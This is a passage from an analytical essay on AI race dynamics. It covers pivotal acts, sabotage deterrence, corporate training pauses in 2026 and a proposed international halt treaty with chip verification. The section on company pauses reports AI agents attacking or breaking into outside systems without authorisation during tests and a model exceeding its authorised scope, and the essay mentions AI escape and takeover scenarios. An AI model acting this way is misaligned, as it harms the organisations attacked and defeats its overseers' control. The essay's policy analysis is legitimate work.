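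Defenders of a pivotal act generally agree that a competent worldwide effort would be better. They say that since none exists, whoever is able to act when it becomes necessary must do so, and that a committee of governments might do it badly. This is a reasonable argument for one emergency action but a weak one for permanent rule. Even if the developer acted once and then handed over its power, competition would return unless governments had agreed on another way to prevent it.

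### The effects of planning to take control

Critch agrees that if the first safe AI leaves the world as it is, somebody will probably build an unsafe one and cause human extinction. But he rejects the conclusion that a company should therefore shut down its rivals by force. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will develop surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to act alone.

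Most of his objections concern the years before the act. A company that plans to hack its competitors, destroy their chips or threaten them has to hire people who accept such methods. Other organisations will be reluctant to work with it, and its own staff will distrust colleagues who question the plan. Employees who leave will tell others about it. Competitors will fear for their safety and race harder. Once the company has a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it before anyone can stop it. In the race model, the plan raises enmity, possibly above 1, the level beyond which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

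Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, if an AI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country builds one unsafely. But he doesn't think AGI companies should develop these methods.

Some of Critch's readers thought he was too hopeful about governments. One wrote that people who favour a pivotal act mostly do so because they are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another, commenting on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* on the forum LessWrong, objected that Critch never showed that acting alone would be harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that this comparison ignores the harm that the intention to act alone does beforehand. He repeated the point in *Pivotal outcomes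 and pivotal processes* and applied it to Yudkowsky's example of burning GPUs.

The readers are right that Critch doesn't compare the odds. But the harm he describes begins as soon as a company adopts the plan, even if it never carries the plan out, whereas the benefit comes only if the company wins the race with an aligned AI. If a company has a one in ten chance of winning that way, the plan does more good than harm on average only if the good it does when the company wins is more than nine times the harm it does when the company doesn't.

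Another commenter suggested that the leading project could instead use its AI to protect people, with vaccines, deterrence and help in negotiating agreements. If its products also sold well, it might, without using force, gain influence faster than anyone else. The commenter conceded that safety measures might hold the project back and let less careful ones overtake it.

### Sabotage before the finish

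The plan would also require governments to stand by while a rival tried to become the ruler of the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that they wouldn't. Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper on natural selection and AI, but this argument, made with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is based on ordinary rivalry between states.

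The central argument appears in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organisation. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases, and may be able to stop it just by threatening to. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side strikes first because the other would retaliate. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes it as extending to physical strikes on computing centres and their energy supplies.

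Alignment doesn't reassure a rival, which is a serious problem for the plan to win with an aligned AI. Suppose a government counts domination by its enemy as a loss of 100, a runaway AI as a loss of 100, and a successful strike with all its consequences as a loss of 20. It should strike once it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of producing superintelligence. If the builders show that their AI will obey them perfectly, the rival will expect domination instead of a runaway AI, and its loss will be the same. The builders could change its calculation by giving it a share of control, but then they would no longer be racing it.

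The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because a country can usually tell when it has suffered a nuclear attack and retaliates afterwards, whereas a country that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before it is built, without knowing how close the project is. The builder also has a strong incentive to hide its progress. If the last stage took only weeks and looked from outside like ordinary work in an existing data centre, the threat might come too late. A strike might also delay the project by only a few months and start a war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable one. They add that the threats would need to be accompanied by stabilising measures.

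A fast and secret project might therefore escape sabotage, but governments that expected such projects would have reason to strike earlier and on weaker evidence. The race to end competition could then lead to war, which it was meant to make impossible.

### Two mistakes that nobody could undo

For the plan to work, a careful developer must finish first with an aligned AI and use its power as promised. It must also replace a careless competitor instead of adding one more, avoid sabotage by its rivals, and keep control long enough to end the competition. Some of these conditions conflict. Secrecy protects the project from sabotage but destroys the trust that would lower hostility. Speed lengthens the lead but leaves less time for alignment. A milder act to end the competition leaves the developer less power to abuse, but competition returns sooner.

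Alexander considers endless competition about as bad as a superintelligence with worthless goals, because he expects either one to destroy everything we value, possibly including consciousness. If he is right, racing to build an aligned superintelligence can make sense even if it is unlikely to succeed. But if competition would preserve a fifth of what matters, as someone persuaded by the case for strategy-stealing might think, racing is better than letting competition continue only if it has more than a one in five chance of ending well. This comparison leaves out the option of waiting.

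An alignment failure in a superintelligence could become permanent within days, whereas selection takes longer and people can still reverse it for a while. Suppose restrained actors hold 99% of the world's resources, and ten more years of research would raise the chance of an aligned superintelligence from 50% to 80%. If unrestrained actors' growth rate is higher by 0.1 a year, the restrained side still holds 97% when the research is finished, so it has lost very little by waiting. If the difference is 0.5 a year, the restrained side holds only 40% and may no longer be strong enough to end the competition. Selection is therefore a reason to hurry only if the difference in growth rates is close to 0.5 a year.

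Yudkowsky's deadline is much tighter, at about two years, and it comes from competition rather than selection, because other developers would reach the same point soon after the leader. A careful developer that paused alone for ten years would lose the race. If everybody stopped, the deadline would be pushed back for as long as the stop held. People could end the stop if it proved to be a mistake, but they couldn't reverse a takeover by a superintelligence.

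## Keeping a lead and spending it on safety: Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the pauses of 2026

A careful developer or alliance could keep a lead over less careful rivals, without taking over the world, and give up part of that lead whenever safety work needed more time. Two 2024 essays recommend something like this. In 2026 the leading AI companies slowed parts of their work several times, which gives some evidence about whether a leader can slow down without falling behind.

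### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China does. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

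Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As in Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs, a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. But even at ten times the normal speed, a two-month lead would equal less than two years of ordinary progress.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead so that developers have time for safety. They may have to stop for six months in the middle of a fast takeoff to check that they can still trust their AIs, or use much of their computing power for alignment. A country two years ahead can "cash in" six months of its lead and still be 18 months ahead. If it is only two months ahead, the same delay puts it four months behind, and he expects it would skip the delay.

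Theft could eliminate a lead very quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks American companies guard their research so poorly that China could steal the main algorithms, or even a finished model, and then move faster by being less careful. He therefore treats security as the most urgent task.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a cheat who built a hundred more would have gained very little. If both had agreed to keep none, a cheat with a hundred would have dominated the other country. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a few months of secret work could give the cheat a permanent advantage.

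Instead Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once America was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. But China would have most reason to sabotage American data centres at that moment. Aschenbrenner recognises this and hopes a generous offer would prevent sabotage. China would also have to trust an American promise that nobody could enforce.

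None of this depends on long-run selection. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robot police could make his rule permanent, and that new weapons could spread to reckless states. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants different values to go on competing. Unlike Bostrom and Alexander, who hoped that a winner would end competition, he wants the winner to protect it. Even if his plan worked perfectly, countries and firms that accepted costly restraints would still grow more slowly than those that didn't.

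### Amodei's coalition and Tegmark's reply

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would gain military superiority through AI and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be better off joining than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

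If the coalition became too strong for any rival to resist, the result would be what some writers call unipolarity. Such a coalition could in principle restrain competition everywhere, but Amodei wants it to promote democracy, so his case too rests mainly on rivalry with authoritarian states. The South African news site Daily Maverick (2024) found the military part of the idea "almost convincing". A writer in Current Affairs later called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic.

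Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to both men in *The Hopium Wars*. He accepts that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a suicide race. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, he argues, so if either side builds it, both lose control of their future. He adds that a Western attempt to win would practically guarantee that China tried too, and that both would neglect safety.

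Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning systems that people can control and use for particular goals, such as designing medicines or driving cars. Developers could build AGI only after giving regulators a numerical estimate of its risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already do. He thinks each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, as it does when it regulates medicines, and that the United States and China could then press everyone else to follow. He would accept waiting a couple of decades for AGI.

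Self-interest will lead a government to adopt the standard only if it believes that it would itself lose control of AGI, since a government that expects to keep control will see the standard as a handicap. Tool AI is also hard to keep as a tool, because competition pushes firms to give it more authority, as with the email assistant in Hendrycks's essay. Tegmark's argument is about rivalry too, but selection would make his remedy harder to maintain.

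A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay identified the main disagreement. Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and the reader guessed that he puts the chance of lasting authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. If hurrying carried a 25% risk of losing control but removed a 50% risk of authoritarian rule, it would be better unless losing control was more than twice as bad as authoritarian rule. If the risk of losing control were 90%, which is nearer to Tegmark's view, hurrying would make sense only if authoritarian rule was more than 1.8 times as bad as losing control.

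Tegmark's premise also makes it nearly useless for one side to wait alone, because a Chinese AGI would escape as well. Another reader argued that the winning move is an agreement, since one side can't end the race by refusing to take part.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by presenting AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner helps create the race he says he is only describing. Tegmark later divided the AI safety community into two camps and called one of them "Race to superintelligence 'safely'", according to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*.

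### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

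*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, says Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. It adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. A second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* advises readers to treat the new version as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Anthropic still intends to publish regular reports on risk, and its chief executive and board can veto large advances in capability.

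The exception follows from Aschenbrenner's reasoning that only a leader with time to spare can be cautious. Suppose a company counts three months as a significant lead and is four months ahead. It can pause for one month, after which its policy no longer requires it to. If several companies are almost level, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause even if all had adopted the policy. In the race model, teams take the most risks when they are nearly level, so the promise would lapse when it was most useful.

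Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that stops while others continue only lets a less careful one take the lead. That is a fair reason not to pause alone for long, but a weaker reason not to delay by a few weeks.

### What the companies paused

In July 2026, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems without permission. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In the same month, employees of many AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask for coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed.

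OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI paused again in September after more unauthorised activity by its agents. The information on Anthropic's delays at the start and end of the year comes from Amodei's statements, collected in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. In the table, pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning is later training by trial and reward.

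| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Its Mythos model | Until June |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
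| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it could detect misuse better |

The companies kept selling their existing models throughout. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

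Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the summer pauses were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and check, and he thought the companies still hadn't used the time to put serious preventative controls in place.

### Amodei changes speed

In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale up quickly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he asked them to slow down. He thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes one or two extra years of alignment work could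 greatly reduce the danger. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

He still wants the United States to stay ahead, but now partly by slowing China down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his methods, including limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). If these worked, American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

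Under his plan, companies would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors on their premises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

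Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman quickly said that OpenAI would too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse, but its developer can still use it to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had just raised $20 billion to expand faster while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

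In the second part of the essay, from November, Amodei explains why he thinks a careful company can improve its competitors, an effect he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

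This part of Amodei's argument is the closest to selection. Companies copy whatever attracts good staff, so a safe practice can spread without anyone ordering it. He is claiming that d, the growth advantage of doing without restraint, is negative for some practices. That is plausible for practices that burden a company little and are easy for recruits to see, such as admitting evaluators. A slower pace is a much greater burden, and recruits can hardly observe it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Anthropic.

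Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raises two more doubts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. And since Amodei admits that the method also works for a company in second place, it gives Anthropic little reason to be first, and being first speeds up everyone else.

### The accord and the dialogue

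Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep the limits on chip exports while asking China to cooperate.

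After a summit in September, both governments nevertheless announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026), and the next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits how fast anyone trains a model, though the incident channel might one day help the two sides check compliance with a stronger agreement.

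On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies signed voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. It extends something like Amodei's first step to several of his rivals, but it sets no common speed, so a company that slows down still puts itself at a disadvantage.

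### Shares, a speed limit and a six-week delay

In its October filing to sell shares on the stock market, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. It also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

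In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let evaluators in but would not slow down any further unless the whole industry did. By his account, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AIs help build better AIs. That makes it hard to see how the company could slow this process for long on its own.

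On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. This was a little more than Mowshowitz had expected. Small-scale research continued. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said the delay had helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others.

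Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it, except for work on safety and security. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and set rules on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Under it, regulators could stop the training of a model that fell short. Earlier in the year, Amodei explained that Anthropic had at first asked only for transparency because a law written before the risks were clear might have missed the important ones.

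Older models and human researchers keep working during the wait, so it costs less time than its length suggests. If research runs at speed v₀ with the older models and v₁ with the new one, a wait of W days sets a company back by

W × (1 − v₀ / v₁)

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so let v₀ be 2. If the new model raises the speed to 2.5, a 14-day wait sets research back 2.8 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 18. If it raises the speed to 10, the same waits set research back about 11 and 72 days. The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is strongest, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It also gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

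The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He had already compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes about six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks at most. With the legal wait Amodei proposes, they would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he said he wanted. If the older models keep most of the research going, the real delay would be much shorter.

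If only Anthropic waits, each of its AI generations takes longer than its rivals' and it falls a little further behind each time. A law that applies to everybody avoids this. In comments quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulator, and that the leading companies would end up writing the rules. Mowshowitz instead complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause if China and everyone else joined it. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states doesn't answer this, because those states would be pausing too.

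### Did competition punish those that paused?

Amodei says that a delay did shorten Anthropic's lead in one case, writing in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in showing that his company makes sacrifices, and nobody outside it can measure how much lead it gave up. But the four-month delay is the longest in the table, so a real loss is believable.

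Revenue is less clear evidence. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, but this was slower than its earlier growth, and it lost ground to OpenAI. Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, a dispute over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused some of its training in the same quarter, so pausing can't explain why one company did better than the other.

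Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their starting price of $83 the week before the November announcement, but rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Investors may also have judged that six weeks would hardly matter.

Even a real penalty would be hard to see over such short periods. Suppose two companies have equal revenue, and pausing lowers one company's growth rate by 0.5 a year until it resumes. After six weeks, its share of their combined revenue would fall from 50% to about 48.6%, a change that one popular product could hide. But if it paused for six weeks in every twelve, its share would fall below 25% in about four and a half years.

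The pauses are also weak evidence about the kind of selection that worries Hendrycks. Like any pause in training, they didn't affect the agents already in use. The two leading developers paused at about the same time, so each gave up less by pausing. They also chose when and what to pause, so they probably chose pauses that wouldn't hurt them much.

Aschenbrenner thought caution was safe only with a lead of about two years, and nobody had one. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Mowshowitz thinks the lead over China is larger and leaves room for more caution. The smallest gaps are between American companies, and export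 controls do not widen them.

Still, Anthropic delayed its next model just after a quarter in which it had struggled against OpenAI, and its policy no longer required it to pause unless it had a significant lead. Competition evidently leaves companies some freedom to be careful for a few weeks. No company has tried a delay of a year, so it is unclear whether competition would allow one.

Outsiders can't confirm how long the delay in November lasts. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough to resume. The embedded evaluators could keep a record to answer such questions, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given the evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets from rivals.

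## An international halt, and how long it could last

The AI companies that paused in 2026 stopped only parts of their work, mostly for weeks, while their rivals carried on. An international halt would stop everyone at once. Campaigners have wanted something like it since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. *Debate series*, which introduced a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum later that year, described the letter as unlikely to succeed but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a strategy.

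In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to show what such a ban could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

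### Four futures

Earlier that year, two MIRI researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. They could build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, and eventually use it to halt frontier AI for years or decades. The United States could race to superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide, roughly as Aschenbrenner proposed. Governments could leave AI companies mostly alone. Or countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage, as in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Barnett and Scher rated the risks of each:

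| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements, and the first row assumes the halt works. If a halt had a one in three chance of collapsing into a race between national projects, a fair rating for loss of control would be about a third of the way from low to high.

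Barnett and Scher ask governments to build the Off Switch now and decide later whether to use it. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could support building it. A halt might then begin with a short pause, possibly by the United States alone, while governments negotiated a longer one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

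### What the draft treaty would forbid

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, governments would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new models well behind today's best. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. If a country openly tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

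The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious project under global monitoring was ready to continue. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

They also want the halt to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model can do great harm just by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people use chips as well as what they train on them. Models may already have reached that point, since METR found that AI help has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress.

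### Where selection enters

MIRI's case for a halt rests on misalignment and rivalry between developers, and does not depend on AI agents evolving. Selection adds a further reason, because a halt could stop developers from producing new kinds of agent before governments have rules about which agents may multiply.

The draft treaty would do only part of this, because it leaves existing models in use. Selection among those agents would continue, as in any pause in training, and the halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind could last decades, so it needs rules for deployed agents early on. Barnett and Scher's version comes closer to providing them because it also covers dangerous deployment.

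The treaty's inspectors could help with this, though Scher and colleagues don't suggest it. If governments knew where nearly all large groups of chips were, they could require anyone using those chips to follow a rule about copying agents. The rule wouldn't cover agents that ran on 16 chips or fewer.

A halt also selects which developers continue. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicts that real pauses would leave some countries out. She expects the researchers who care least about safety to take jobs with laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and governments outside the agreement would invest heavily while they had a chance to get ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom also warns of "selection effects" that would leave AI development to the least cooperative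 states and to secret programmes.

Suppose careful developers do 80% of frontier research and careless ones do 20%, and a halt stops 95% of the careful research but only half of the careless. Careless developers then do 71% of the remaining research, although they do half as much as before and total research has fallen by 86%. This is a large improvement for someone who fears that a single careless project will cause a disaster, but it is mixed for someone who fears selection, because the careless developers would have the best models and the most recent experience when the halt ended.

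Scher and colleagues accept that a halt has to cover every country. They expect the United States and China could together bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning those that refused. This approach is plausible for countries that need American or Chinese chips. But it may also eventually require force, and Belrose fears that governments inside the agreement would be tempted to go to war with those outside it.

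### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A government could sign the treaty and cheat, so verifiers would have at least two jobs: finding the chips, and checking that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these separately. Scher and colleagues would find chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They reject the cheaper option of tracking only new chips, even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips.

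That number can be small. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it runs at half speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 23,000 chip-days. A thousand hidden chips could finish it in just over three weeks. But a run a hundred times larger, closer to the current frontier, would need 100,000 chips for the same three weeks, which are much harder to hide. By setting the limit so low, Scher and colleagues give inspectors time to find a violation before it becomes dangerous.

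Better algorithms would use up this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Running at half speed, the 16 chips that anyone may keep would take about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the estimated rate of progress, the same chips could match the result in 16 months after one year, and in less than two months after three years. After ten years, a single chip could do it in under ten hours. Some improvements come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

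*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the computing limit as algorithms improve. This would work for a few years, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes also banning research that could help developers evade inspection, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers.

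A research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can't detect an idea by its electricity use. Scher and colleagues think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Barnett and Scher cite the precedent of governments giving former Soviet scientists incentives to stay out of nuclear weapons work. They also acknowledge that AI may one day make human experts largely obsolete, and interviews would then uncover much less.

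### The end of a halt

Belrose estimates the compute overhang that a halt could create. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, so for the same money developers could buy 16 times as much after a ten-year halt and 256 times as much after 20 years. Existing models would also improve during the halt, because cheaper chips would let them try many answers and check their own work.

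Governments could lift the limit in steps. To spread a 16-fold jump over five years, they would have to double the permitted computing every 15 months, on top of any hardware gains. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to such a schedule, particularly if countries outside the agreement were catching up. A cap on chip production would deal with the cause. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling the chip industry, which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using current AI.

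Belrose also argues that a halt would harm safety research itself. Researchers learn by testing ideas on capable models, and she thinks they produced little of value before GPT-3, when they had no such models. A halt now would leave them with far stronger systems than GPT-4, the model they would have had if a pause had begun in 2023, so her objection is somewhat weaker than it was. Amodei made much the same point when he explained why slowing down is more useful now than it was then.

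Bostrom describes how a halt could also become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation will postpone the decision. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single global authority would have no competitors. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, describes a more limited proposal in which countries pause only until they have set up a regulator. He adds that regulators tend to fail by stopping good things along with bad ones, and gives American nuclear power as an example.

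Belrose's deepest objection is that even if a halt worked, a body strong enough to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. They would limit the treaty's powers narrowly and divide control between countries. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon and will obey its owners. But they also expect it to escape its owners' control, so they can't count both outcomes as risks of not halting without giving each a probability.

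### Why an agreement may run out

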